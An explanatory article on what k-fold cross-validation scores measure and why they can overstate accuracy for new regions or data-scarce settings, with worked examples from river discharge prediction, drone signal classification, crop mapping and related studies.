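# K-fold cross-validation and accuracy in unseen, data-scarce settings

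## What does k-fold cross-validation over whole units measure?

Cross-validation methods estimate how well a predictive model will do on data it wasn't trained on. In the most common version, k-fold cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds. The analyst trains the model on all the folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used once for testing. The average of the k results is the cross-validation score. Researchers in medicine, chemistry, ecology and engineering routinely use this method, often with k set to 5 or 10, and many treat the score as a forecast of how the model will do in practice. The accuracy of that forecast depends on what the analyst put into the folds and where people will use the model.

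Many rivers have no working gauge. Funato and Sawada (2025) note in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* that the Global Runoff Data Centre has recorded 10,831 river gauges worldwide, but many were inactive by 2015. The active ones are mostly in North America, Europe and Australia, while large parts of Asia, Africa and South America have few. A hydrologist who wants a flood model for unmeasured rivers cannot check its predictions there, so she tests it on rivers that do have gauges. She hides one in ten, trains the model on the rest, predicts the hidden ones, and repeats this until each river has been hidden once. Funato and Sawada did this with 87 Japanese river basins (a basin is the land that drains into one river) in 12 folds, which left about 91% of the basins for training in each round. Their score therefore measures accuracy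 on ungauged basins in Japan when about nine in ten basins have gauges, and it may not carry over to a country with only a handful of gauges.

### Units, groups and the target setting

A *unit* is one of the things a model must generalise across, such as a river basin, a hospital, a molecule family or a dataset. Each unit has many rows of data. A basin might have one row per day, with that day's rainfall, temperature and flow, and a hospital might have one row per patient. A *group* is a set of related units, such as all the basins in one region. The *target setting* is the set of units on which people will use the model, which might not resemble the units the analyst has.

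Suppose the hydrologist has 20 gauged basins, five in each of four regions, with 1,000 days of records per basin. That makes 20,000 rows, and the hydrologist can cross-validate on them in at least three ways.

*Row-wise k-fold* shuffles all 20,000 days and splits them into ten folds of 2,000. Every basin then contributes days to both training and test. For a typical test day, the chance that both neighboring days are also in the test fold is about 1%, so the model has almost always trained on an adjacent day from the same river.

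*Unit-level k-fold* puts two whole basins in each fold, so each round trains on 18 basins and tests on two whose records the model has never used. Hydrologists call this random-basin test prediction in ungauged basins, or PUB. Because each fold holds only two basins, at least three of a test basin's four regional neighbours are always in the training set.

*Group holdout*, also called leave-one-group-out, holds out one whole region at a time. Each of its four rounds trains on 15 basins from three regions and tests on the five basins of the fourth. When applied to rivers, it is called prediction in ungauged regions (PUR).

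| Procedure | Contents of a fold | Rounds | Training data in each round | What is new at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-wise 10-fold | 2,000 random days | 10 | 18,000 days from all 20 basins | Days |
| Unit-level 10-fold | 2 random basins | 10 | 18 basins, all four regions | Basins |
| Group holdout | 5 basins of one region | 4 | 15 basins, three regions | A region |

In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial built around biomedical data, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) treat each grouped design as an estimate for a different condition of use and do not rank the grouped designs from lax to strict. They also accept row-wise splits in some cases. For example, a brain-signal model that will serve one known patient may legitimately train on that patient's earlier recordings. By the same logic, row-wise folds would suit a hydrologist who only wants to fill gaps in the record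 of a river that already has a gauge, but not one who wants predictions for an ungauged river.

### Why row-wise folds leak

The problem with row-wise folds is *leakage*, in which the model gets information in training that it would not have in use. For example, in activity recognition, where models infer from sensors whether a person is walking or sitting, researchers cut a continuous sensor stream into short, often overlapping windows and shuffle them into random folds. A test window may then share half its readings with a training window. Even without overlap, two consecutive windows of somebody walking look nearly the same. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 studies published between 2017 and 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits.

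Some of those studies also tested on people whose data the model had never used, and scores generally fell. An eating detector's score dropped from 94.4% under 10-fold to 89% when its developers held out one person at a time. In three of the studies, the developers attributed such drops only to people performing the same activity differently, while Tello and colleagues attribute them to dependence between windows. Comparing the two scores cannot separate these explanations, because a model trained on a person's own data benefits from both effects.

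A simulation can settle this question because the experimenter knows the right answer. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) combines a simulation with real data on identifying drones by their radio signals. The real dataset, DroneRF, consists of a few continuous recordings that researchers cut into many short segments. Two drone models, AR and Bebop, have four independent recordings each. With segments shuffled into random folds, a classifier told the two apart with a macro-F1 of 0.74 (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes). When Shulman held out whole recordings, macro-F1 fell to 0.46, about what guessing achieves.

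Each recording has its own background interference and its own path from drone to receiver, and all its segments carry the same label. If some of those segments are in the training set, a classifier can label the others by recognizing the recording's interference and signal path.

Shulman's simulation reproduces the effect under control. Each artificial segment has 20 features. One differs between the two drones, weakly enough that the best possible accuracy on a new recording is about 0.65. The other 19 carry only the recording's fingerprint. With eight recordings per drone, and fingerprint strength expressed relative to the noise within a recording, a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) gave these balanced accuracies:

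| Fingerprint strength | Row-wise folds | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With no fingerprint, the two tests agree. As the fingerprint gets stronger, the row-wise score rises to nearly perfect, while the whole-unit score falls to chance because the one useful feature gets lost among the others. A classical result by Thomas Cover explains why having so few recordings is a problem. A flat boundary can separate sixteen recordings in a space of 19 fingerprint dimensions, whatever their labels, so the classifier can sort them perfectly without learning anything about drones. Adding recordings helps only slowly. At strength 2, the row-wise score was 0.999 with two recordings per drone and still 0.972 with 32.

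The simulation leaves little doubt about the mechanism, but the size of the drop on the real data is much less certain because it is based on eight recordings. Shulman's 95% interval for the score with whole recordings kept together, 0.44 to 0.47, is surely too narrow because it comes from resampling individual predictions as if they were independent. Another analysis in the same study, which also kept whole recordings together, gave 0.52.

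Dependent rows also make a dataset look larger than it is. Baygin and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (\bar{m} - 1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows, $\bar{m}$ the average number of rows per unit, and $\rho$ the correlation between rows of the same unit. For 600 brain-signal segments from 30 people, with $\rho = 0.6$, the formula gives about 48. In a constructed teaching example with those dimensions, accuracy is 97.0% under row-wise 10-fold cross-validation and 71.0% when one person is held out at a time.

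Unit-level k-fold prevents this leak by keeping all the rows of a basin or patient on one side of the split, and it needs no more model fits than row-wise k-fold. It does not address how many units the model trains on or how closely they resemble those in the target setting.

### Scoring a river: NSE and KGE

Before averaging anything over basins, hydrologists need a score for each one. The older of their two usual choices is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, NSE, which compares the model's squared errors with those of a flat line at the basin's mean flow:

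$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_{\text{sim},t} - Q_{\text{obs},t})^2}{\sum_t (Q_{\text{obs},t} - \bar{Q}_{\text{obs}})^2}$$

$Q_{\text{sim},t}$ is the simulated flow on day $t$, $Q_{\text{obs},t}$ is the observed flow, and $\bar{Q}_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed mean. A perfect model scores 1. A model that is only as accurate as always predicting the observed mean scores 0, and a less accurate model scores below 0, with no lower limit.

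The Kling–Gupta efficiency, KGE, splits the error into three parts:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{sim}}}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mu_{\text{sim}}}{\mu_{\text{obs}}} - 1\right)^2}$$

The correlation $r$ measures timing, the ratio of standard deviations measures how strongly flow varies, and the ratio of means measures overall bias. A perfect score is again 1, but 0 has no special meaning. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) calculated in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that always predicting the mean flow gives a KGE of $1 - \sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41, because its correlation counts as 0, its variability ratio is 0 and its bias ratio is 1. A model with a KGE of −0.2 therefore still beats the mean flow, although many papers treat any negative KGE as failure.

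KGE and NSE scores cannot be converted into each other. Knoben and colleagues added a constant error to the observed flow of several American rivers. In a river with steady flow, adding 0.45 mm a day gave a KGE of 0.61 and an NSE of −0.95. In a river with very variable flow, adding 0.7 mm a day gave a KGE of 0.03 and an NSE of 0.96.

Studies usually report the median over test basins, since one basin with a very poor score can greatly lower the mean. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports results from a single split of whole basins. Models trained on 928 basins around the world reached a median NSE of 0.43 on 399 others, and an American version with 278 training basins and 120 test basins reached the same median. Both did worse than the same kind of model split by time, where the test basins also supplied training data. Some of that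 gap comes from predicting a river without its own record.

### What the average estimates

Let there be $n$ units, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the complete learning procedure, which turns a training set into a model. Write $D$ for all the data and $F(u)$ for the fold that contains unit $u$. The unit-level score is then

$$\hat{S}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \ell\big(u,\ \mathcal{A}(D \setminus F(u))\big)$$

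where $\ell$ is the error on unit $u$ of a model trained without that unit's fold. If the units are independent draws from one pool, the expected value of $\hat{S}_k$ is the average error of models trained on $n(k-1)/k$ units from that pool and tested on a new unit from the same pool.

Strictly speaking, the cross-validation score describes the learning procedure, since the model that the analyst ends up using was not itself tested. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) stress this in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* because newcomers often ask which of the k models to keep. The analyst keeps none of them and trains a new one on all the data.

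Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise and fixed input features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same inputs and fresh outcomes would estimate that error just as well. The proof covers only linear models, so it is only suggestive for a neural network trained on river basins. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the usual 90% confidence intervals failed to contain the true error 31% of the time, because the folds share training data and their errors are correlated. The intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

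The size of the training set in the definition follows from k. The last two columns apply this relationship to two real collections, the 87 Japanese basins and a set of 531 American ones. *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* (2020) describes a test that divides the American basins at random into 12 groups, and notes that this does not hold out any contiguous region.

| k | Share of units in training, (k−1)/k | Training basins out of 87 | Training basins out of 531 |
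|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 43–44 | 265–266 |
| 5 | 80% | 69–70 | 424–425 |
| 10 | 90% | 78–79 | 477–478 |
| 12 | 91.7% | 79–80 | 486–487 |

K-fold cross-validation trains each model on roughly half of the units or more, so an analyst with 531 basins cannot find out how the model would do with only 20 by changing k.

### Why textbooks call the score pessimistic

Statistics texts warn that k-fold is biased, but the bias is towards underestimating the final model's accuracy. The tested models train on $(k-1)/k$ of the units, whereas the final model trains on all of them. If more data makes for better models, the final model should do slightly better than the score. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, shows the effect with a simple classifier on the Iris data, a standard teaching set of 150 flowers. Average accuracy over 50 random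 splits was 95% when the classifier trained on half the flowers and 96% when it trained on 90% of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that average error falls with the number of training units $m$ as $a + b/m$, where $a$ is the error that no amount of data removes. The final model, trained on all $n$ units, then has error $a + b/n$, and the k-fold score exceeds this by $b/(n(k-1))$. This excess is 100% of $b/n$, the part of the error that more data could reduce, when k = 2, about 11% when k = 10, and about 9% when k = 12. Real learning curves have other shapes, and Tsamardinos and colleagues caution that the size of the bias depends on where the method is on its learning curve, which nobody knows in advance. Bates and colleagues find the bias negligible next to random variation when a model has few parameters and many observations, but possibly appreciable when the number of features grows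 along with the data.

The rule has exceptions, since a few learning methods do not improve steadily with more data. A more common problem arises when the analyst tries many configurations and reports the best score, which is partly due to luck because the scores are noisy. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 samples, this optimism was often between 5% and 10% in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training set and keeps the outer test folds out of it.

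For a learning procedure fixed in advance, the textbook result is that k-fold cross-validation tends to underestimate accuracy. This holds if the new units come from the same pool as the old ones and the final model is trained on at least as many units as the models tested in cross-validation. A hydrologist with three gauged basins in an unfamiliar climate meets neither condition, so cross-validation can overestimate accuracy there.

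## Why can the score be too high for a setting with little data?

Baygin and colleagues define the target of validation as the learning procedure's expected error at the intended training size, in the setting where people will use the model. A k-fold score over several hundred well-measured basins doesn't estimate this for a hydrologist with three gauged basins, because both the training size and the setting are different.

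Three effects can make the target error larger than the k-fold error. *Quantity* is the effect of having fewer training units. *Proximity* is the effect of having no training units similar to the test unit, for instance none from its region. *Coverage* is the effect of distribution shift, where the labelled units come from a population that differs from the target setting.

Write $E(q,p,c)$ for the expected error, with one letter for each difference. A letter is 0 when that condition matches the k-fold test and 1 when it matches the target setting. The gap is then

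$$E(1,1,1) - E(0,0,0) = \underbrace{E(1,0,0) - E(0,0,0)}_{\text{quantity}} + \underbrace{E(1,1,0) - E(1,0,0)}_{\text{proximity}} + \underbrace{E(1,1,1) - E(1,1,0)}_{\text{coverage}}$$

The two intermediate errors are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The identity therefore holds for any model and any measure of error. A term can still be negative, because the target setting may be easier than the labelled pool.

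### A worked example with ten regions

In this made-up example, ten regions have ten units each, and each unit has one value to predict, such as a basin's average runoff. That value is the sum of an overall mean, a region effect with variance 4 that all units in the region share, and a unit effect with variance 1. The model predicts a new unit's value as the average of the values of the training units in its region. If the region has no training units, the model uses the average of the known regions' means.

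In a known region, the prediction and the new unit share the same region effect, so it cancels. The remaining error comes from the new unit's own effect, with variance 1, and the sampling error of an average over $m$ training units, with variance $1/m$, so the expected squared error is $1 + 1/m$.

In an unseen region nothing cancels. The new region effect adds 4 and the unit effect adds 1. The average of $R$ region means, with $m$ units in each region, also misses the overall mean by a random amount. The expected squared error is

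$$4 + 1 + \frac{4 + 1/m}{R}$$

If the new region's population mean differs from the training population's by $\delta$, the model's predictions are off by a further $\delta$ on average, which adds $\delta^2$ to the expected squared error.

| Test situation | Training units | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, each fold holding one unit per region | 9 in each of 10 regions | 1 + 1/9 | 1.11 |
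| Final model, new unit in a known region | 10 in each of 10 regions | 1 + 1/10 | 1.10 |
| Known region with little data | 2 in that region | 1 + 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Unseen region | 10 in each of 9 regions | 5 + 4.1/9 | 5.46 |
| Unseen region, little data anywhere | 2 in each of 3 regions | 5 + 4.5/3 | 6.50 |
| Unseen region, population mean shifted by 2 | 10 in each of 9 regions | 5 + 4.1/9 + 2² | 9.46 |

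In the known regions, 10-fold cross-validation slightly overestimates the final model's error (1.11 versus 1.10), consistent with the textbook result. In an unseen region, the error is 5.46, about five times as large. Both tests train on 90 units, so the amount of training data does not explain the difference. Always predicting the true overall mean would give an error of 5, the variance of all units together. On a scale like NSE, where that baseline scores 0, the 10-fold test gives 0.78 and the unseen region gives −0.09.

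*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) also splits the error at a new hospital into the error in estimating the common pattern, the variance between hospitals and the variance within them. Only the estimation error shrinks with more training data. One simulated case had ten training clusters of 20 observations and the same variances, 4 and 1. The error in new clusters was about 5.4 to 5.5. The formula above gives 5.4, but it leaves out the small error added by estimating the effects of the paper's ten predictors.

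The researchers also ran the comparison on real intensive-care records. A model trained on 813 stays at ten hospitals predicted the logarithm of the length of stay with a squared error of 0.20 for other patients at those hospitals and 0.53 for patients at 20 hospitals that were not in its training data. The researchers deliberately picked hospitals with unusual average stays, so the gap would probably be smaller at a typical new hospital.

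The gap depends on how much regions differ. If the region variance in the example were 0.1 instead of 4, the error in an unseen region would be about 1.12, and the k-fold score would be almost right. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) reports the same pattern for clustered data in general: the error on new clusters rises as the clusters become more variable.

### Why the three terms have no fixed sizes

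Suppose that the target setting has all three problems at once. The hydrologist has two units in each of three regions, and wants predictions for a fourth region from the shifted population. The error is 6.50 + 4 = 10.50, which is 9.39 above the k-fold error. How much of that comes from each difference depends on which condition changes first:

| Order of the changes | Quantity | Proximity | Coverage |
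|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, proximity, coverage | 0.39 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Proximity, quantity, coverage | 1.04 | 4.34 | 4.00 |
| Coverage, quantity, proximity | 0.39 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| Average over all six orders | 0.72 | 6.67 | 2.00 |

Changing coverage first does not reduce accuracy, because the model still has training units from the new region, and their average already includes the shift. Once those units are gone, the model cannot learn about the shift, and the same change reduces accuracy by 4. Losing training units reduces accuracy more in an unseen region than in a known one, because the model then relies on an average over only three regions.

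Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, met the same difficulty when they divided a fall in accuracy among several distribution shifts. They used the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each contribution over every possible order, as in the last row of the table. This requires the error under combinations of shifts that nobody has observed, so they estimate it by reweighting the training data. The estimate assumes that the causal structure of the data is known and that the target contains no values absent from the training data. The second assumption fails in the cases that matter most here, such as a desert river when every gauged river is in a wet climate. A claim that proximity causes, say, half of a gap therefore means little unless the order of the comparisons is given.

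### Two kinds of data-scarce use

"Data-scarce" can describe two different uses of a model. A national water agency may train a model only on its own few gauged basins, or a team may train one on every well-measured basin in the world and apply it in a country with no gauges.

Quantity matters most for the agency. In the example, a region with two known units has an error of 1.50, only moderately worse than 1.11, because the model is just an average with one number to learn per region. A neural network has far more to learn and can fail completely with few units. Funato and Sawada found that the median KGE of an LSTM, a neural network for time series, fell from 0.55 to −0.04 when only 23% of their Japanese basins were gauged. They think earlier 12-fold tests do not establish how accurate such networks are in truly data-scarce regions.

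For the team with the global model, proximity and coverage matter most, and more data from the same regions barely helps. With unlimited units in the example's nine known regions, the error in an unseen region would still be 5.44. Adding regions helps more, though the error can never go below 5. Zhang, Do and Lee's simulation shows the same pattern. Going from 20 to 100 observations in each of ten clusters lowered the error in new clusters only from 5.47 to 5.45, while spreading a fixed 200 observations over 40 clusters instead of five lowered it from 5.90 to 5.21. *Mitigating Prediction Error of Deep Learning Streamflow Models in Large Data‐Sparse Regions* describes predicting streamflow across a whole ungauged region as drastically harder than predicting it for basins with similar neighbors.

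Many real projects have a little data from the target setting. *Predicting streamflow with LSTM networks using global datasets* (2023) distinguishes "zero-shot" prediction, in which the model gets no flow records from the target basin, from fine-tuning, in which it gets a few years of them. It also reviews an earlier study in which researchers trained a network on American basins, fine-tuned it on short records from Chile, Britain and China, and obtained good predictions there.

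The example suggests why a little local data is so valuable. Using only one known unit from the new region lowers the error from 5.46 to 2.00, and using two lowers it to 1.50. The best weighted combination of those two units with the 90 units from the nine distant regions lowers it only to about 1.45. The distant units add so little because the model in this example can learn only their average. A river model can also learn how rainfall becomes runoff, which partly carries over to a new region.

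### Why labelled units cluster in rich places

Measurements need continued funding. Even in the United States, the federal streamflow network covers less than 1% of stream reaches, according to *Time series predictions in unmonitored sites*, a survey of machine learning for water resources. Of 185,000 American lakes of at least four hectares, just over 12,000 have even one surface temperature measurement, and fewer than 5% of those lakes have measurements from ten or more days. Poorer countries usually have less data, and river records are longer where national income is higher.

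Cost and convenience also determine which units get measured within a country. *Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network* found that most of the world's river gauges are on large rivers that flow all year. People who collect crop labels drive along roads and skip fields that are small or hard to reach. The labelled units therefore differ from the rest of the world in size, climate, terrain and wealth, any of which may affect how hard a unit is to predict.

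Clustered samples distort a k-fold score because a held-out unit in a crowded area usually has close neighbors in training, which units in the target setting lack, and because areas with no labels never appear in a test fold. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) studied both effects in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, using a simulated map of forest biomass in the Amazon for which they knew the true value everywhere. They trained random forests on four kinds of sample: spread at random, missing some areas, tightly clustered, and confined to a region separate from the mapped one.

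Their measure of difficulty is the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point. With the randomly spread sample, random folds reproduced those distances, so ordinary cross-validation was suitable. With the other three samples, the test points in random folds were much closer to the training data than the places on the map were, so the estimated error was often too low. Folds built to match the real distances gave reliable estimates for the first three samples. For the separate region, even these folds gave an over-optimistic estimate, because no split of the labelled points can reproduce conditions that none of them have.

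Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage term more directly in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*. They used five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations give the crop in every declared field, so a classifier's true score is known. They simulated six ways in which field teams collect labels, such as favoring large fields or staying in one pilot region, and drew 1,000 labels each time. They then compared the cross-validated macro-F1 with the true macro-F1 over the whole region. The two agreed to within 0.01 when they drew labels uniformly. The next table gives the overestimate for the worst collection practice in each region, for random folds and for folds made of whole 5 km blocks, which separate the test fields from nearby training fields.

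| Region | Overestimate with random folds | Overestimate with 5 km blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse, France | 0.170 | 0.166 |
| Goriška, Slovenia | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, France | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Hérault, France | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| Osnabrück, Germany | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Splitting the data into spatial blocks removed most of the error in Bouches-du-Rhône, which suggests that nearby training fields had inflated the score there. It changed almost nothing in Vaucluse, Goriška and Hérault, because the test fields in every block still came from the kinds of place the field teams preferred. A biased sample does little harm when the classifier is about as accurate on the fields the teams missed as on those they sampled, as in Osnabrück. The researchers chose regions where they expected large gaps between the score and the actual accuracy, so these figures are near the upper end of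 what such practices cause.

Kenya has no complete register, so the true score there was estimated by giving more weight to labels from under-sampled conditions. For a set of labels collected from roads with helmet cameras, this lowered macro-F1 from 0.93 with random folds to 0.61. Almost all the weight fell on a few labels, equivalent to about 20 out of 2,478, and the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82. It is credible that random folds gave too high a score, but how much too high is very uncertain.

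Some units in the target setting may also be harder to predict, whatever data the model is trained on. Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg (2026), in *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution*, analyzed Google's global flood model and found that a basin's aridity affected accuracy more than whether it had a gauge. They estimated that putting gauges on every river would raise NSE by about 0.1 on average, with the largest gains in Africa. More gauges would therefore close only part of the accuracy gap between wet, well-measured countries and dry, unmeasured ones.

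A setting with little data can also have worse inputs. The 2023 study of global datasets trained the same kind of network on 516 American basins twice, once with detailed American weather data and once with a coarser global dataset. The median NSE was 0.71 with the American data and 0.54 with the global data, although the global data did better in the west and northwest of the country. A country without its own detailed weather data has to use global data, and a k-fold score based on the American data would not reflect that.

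### Tuning on units that the target setting lacks

An analyst usually chooses a model's hyperparameters, such as the size of a neural network or the number of passes through the data, by trying several values and keeping the ones that do best on validation units. If the validation units come from the data-rich pool, the chosen values may suit that pool and do badly elsewhere.

In the ten-region example, suppose the hydrologist is choosing between the region averages and a rule that predicts from climate alone, and that climate explains half the variance between regions. Ignoring the error in estimating the relationship, the climate rule has an error of about 2 + 1 = 3 in every region. Tenfold cross-validation favors the region averages because it estimates their error at 1.11. But their error in an unseen region is 5.46, so the k-fold test has overstated the accuracy of the chosen model and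 picked the one that is much worse there. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that random folds cannot reveal that a model has overfitted to local patterns, because the test folds contain the same patterns.

Nested cross-validation does not correct this overestimate, because its inner validation units come from the same data-rich pool as the outer ones. It corrects a different problem, the optimism that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) demonstrates that optimism on every benchmark it includes.

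Developers often decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a development set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. A language with almost no labelled text would have no such set. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2019) repeats earlier experiments with and without development sets in the target language, and accuracy differed by up to 18%. Using a development set could make the score too high or too low, depending on how well the set represented the target.

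The problem may be small if the analyst keeps the validation data realistic. *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (2020), a study of African languages, used settings tuned on English and shrank the development set by the same factor as the training set, down to ten sentences of each. These choices had only a small effect on performance.

When the target's location is known, the analyst can also tune on validation units that are as far from the remaining data as the target is. Castruccio (2026), in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, did this for 25 methods on 29 old contest leaderboards. He matched the distances of the validation points to those of the contest's test points, which required only coordinates, not hidden values. On 27 leaderboards, ordinary random folds met that condition. On the other two,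 where the test points lay under large clouds in a satellite image, he used cloud-shaped folds.

### Averages over mostly data-rich units

A score can also mislead because of how the analyst summarizes it. Suppose a test has 100 basins, of which 80 are in well-gauged regions with an NSE of 0.7 and 20 are in poorly gauged regions with an NSE of −0.2. The median is 0.7 and the mean is 0.52. If the 20 poorly gauged basins fell to −5, the mean would drop to −0.44, but the median would stay at 0.7. The median is robust to a single very poor basin, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect failure in any minority of basins, however severe. Someone planning to use the model in a poorly gauged region needs the score for the 20 poorly gauged basins.

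Weather forecasting, where analysts usually average errors over the whole globe, has the same problem even without cross-validation. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) found that the accuracy of each of six AI weather models varied by country, subregion and income level, and between land and water. According to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026), Linsenmeier and Shrader found that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in low-income countries. A newer AI model improved forecasts overall, but more so in wealthier and more densely populated regions, so average accuracy worldwide can rise while the gap between regions widens.

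Governments can use poverty maps to decide where aid goes. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), models scored higher on random splits, which can put nearby places in both the training and test data, than when whole administrative divisions were held out. A national average also hid the provinces where the models did badly. The scores gave every administrative area equal weight, whatever its population, so they did not measure how many poor people a program based on the map would miss.

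## What happens to accuracy when there are fewer training units?

Measuring how accuracy changes with fewer training units requires a learning curve, because k-fold cross-validation trains on about the same number of units in every round. The analyst keeps the test units fixed, trains on three other units, then ten, then twenty, and plots accuracy against the number of training units. Funato and Sawada drew such a curve for their 87 Japanese basins in July 2025 to find out how much of the accuracy in 12-fold tests remains when few basins have gauges.

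### Two models for 87 Japanese basins

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent neural network that processes a series of days in order. Its internal memory lets it represent water held in snow or soil before it reaches the river. Funato and Sawada trained one LSTM on all the gauged basins together, using daily rainfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water would evaporate if there were plenty of it), plus fixed attributes of each basin such as terrain, soil and land use. The trained network can then predict river flow in an ungauged basin from that basin's weather and attributes alone.

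HYPER, their own model, starts from 43 conceptual hydrological models. Each is a small set of equations that moves water between stores such as snow, soil and groundwater. Hydrologists normally calibrate such a model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches a river's record. Funato and Sawada skipped this and kept the default parameters. HYPER then works in three steps:

1. In each gauged basin, it gives each of the 43 models a weight according to how well that model matches the observed flow, and averages them.
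2. A second component predicts the error of that average and corrects it. This is a reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Only its output weights need fitting, and one linear regression does that.
3. For an ungauged basin, HYPER has to guess the weights. Funato and Sawada compressed the 243 weights of each gauged basin (43 for averaging and 200 for the correction) into three numbers, and used regression to predict those three numbers from the basin's attributes.

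They also tried a simpler version of HYPER, which copies all the weights from the nearest gauged basin.

The two models need very different amounts of data. The 43 hydrological models already contain much of what hydrologists know about how rain becomes runoff, so data from the gauged basins are needed only to learn how to weight them and how those weights relate to basin attributes. The LSTM in these tests has 256 hidden units and more than 260,000 weights, which start at random values.

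In the 12-fold test, both models trained on the years 1993–2000 and predicted 2001–2006.

| 12-fold test, 87 basins | LSTM | HYPER |
|---|---|---|
| Median NSE | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Median KGE | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Computing time per basin | about 95 minutes | about 5 minutes |

An analyst would choose the LSTM based on NSE, but the two models tie on KGE, so an analyst using that metric might choose HYPER because it takes less compute to run.

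### From 70 gauged basins down to three

For the learning curve, Funato and Sawada set aside 17 test basins, picked in order of longitude to cover different parts of Japan. From the other 70 basins they drew 3, 10, 20, 30, 50 or 70 at random, trained both models on them and predicted the test basins. They repeated this 100 times for each size. They then averaged each test basin's score over the 100 draws, and the table gives the median of these averages.

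| Training basins | Share of the 87 | NSE, HYPER | NSE, LSTM | KGE, HYPER | KGE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | −0.61 | −0.28 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.48 | −0.61 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 34% | 0.50 | −1.01 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.55 | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 70 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

When the number of training basins fell from 70 to 20, HYPER's NSE dropped by 0.10, while the LSTM's dropped from 0.50 to −0.61. An NSE below zero is worse than always predicting the basin's mean flow. That baseline is a little too strict, because nobody knows the mean flow of a river without a gauge. But a flood forecaster could hardly use predictions with errors larger than the river's own variation.

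At 20 basins, the model that won the 12-fold test on NSE is far behind the one that lost it. This is what makes the study awkward for k-fold: besides giving too high a score, the test can pick the wrong model. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model's error falls with the number of training units $m$ as $a + b/m$, the illustrative curve from the discussion of k-fold bias. A flexible model tends to have a low floor $a$ and a large $b$, and a model with a lot of built-in knowledge tends to have a higher floor and a small $b$. The two errors are equal at

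$$m^* = \frac{b_{\text{flexible}} - b_{\text{built-in}}}{a_{\text{built-in}} - a_{\text{flexible}}}$$

For example, if the flexible model has a made-up error floor of 0.30 and $b = 5$, and the other model has a floor of 0.40 and $b = 1$, their errors are equal at 40 training units. A 12-fold test that trains on 80 units gives errors of 0.36 for the flexible model and 0.41 for the other, so the flexible model would be chosen. With only 20 training units, the errors are 0.55 and 0.45, so the other model would be better.

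The Japanese data only partly fit this pattern. On the 17 test basins, HYPER already leads the LSTM by 0.58 to 0.50 with 70 training basins, so the curve never shows the LSTM losing a lead. The LSTM leads only in the 12-fold test, which trained on 79 or 80 basins and tested on all 87. HYPER scored higher with 70 training basins than in the 12-fold test, so the 17 test basins are probably easier than average for it. The choice of test basins may therefore explain part of the change in ranking. The LSTM's sharp drop between 70 and 20 training basins is easier to interpret because the test basins stay the same.

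The ranking of HYPER's two versions does reverse on a fixed test set when there are few training basins. With ten or more, the regression version is more accurate than the version that copies weights from the nearest basin. With three, the copying version is more accurate, with an NSE of −0.17 against −0.61 and a KGE of 0.30 against 0.07. Three basins give a regression very little data to fit, whereas there is always a nearest basin to copy from.

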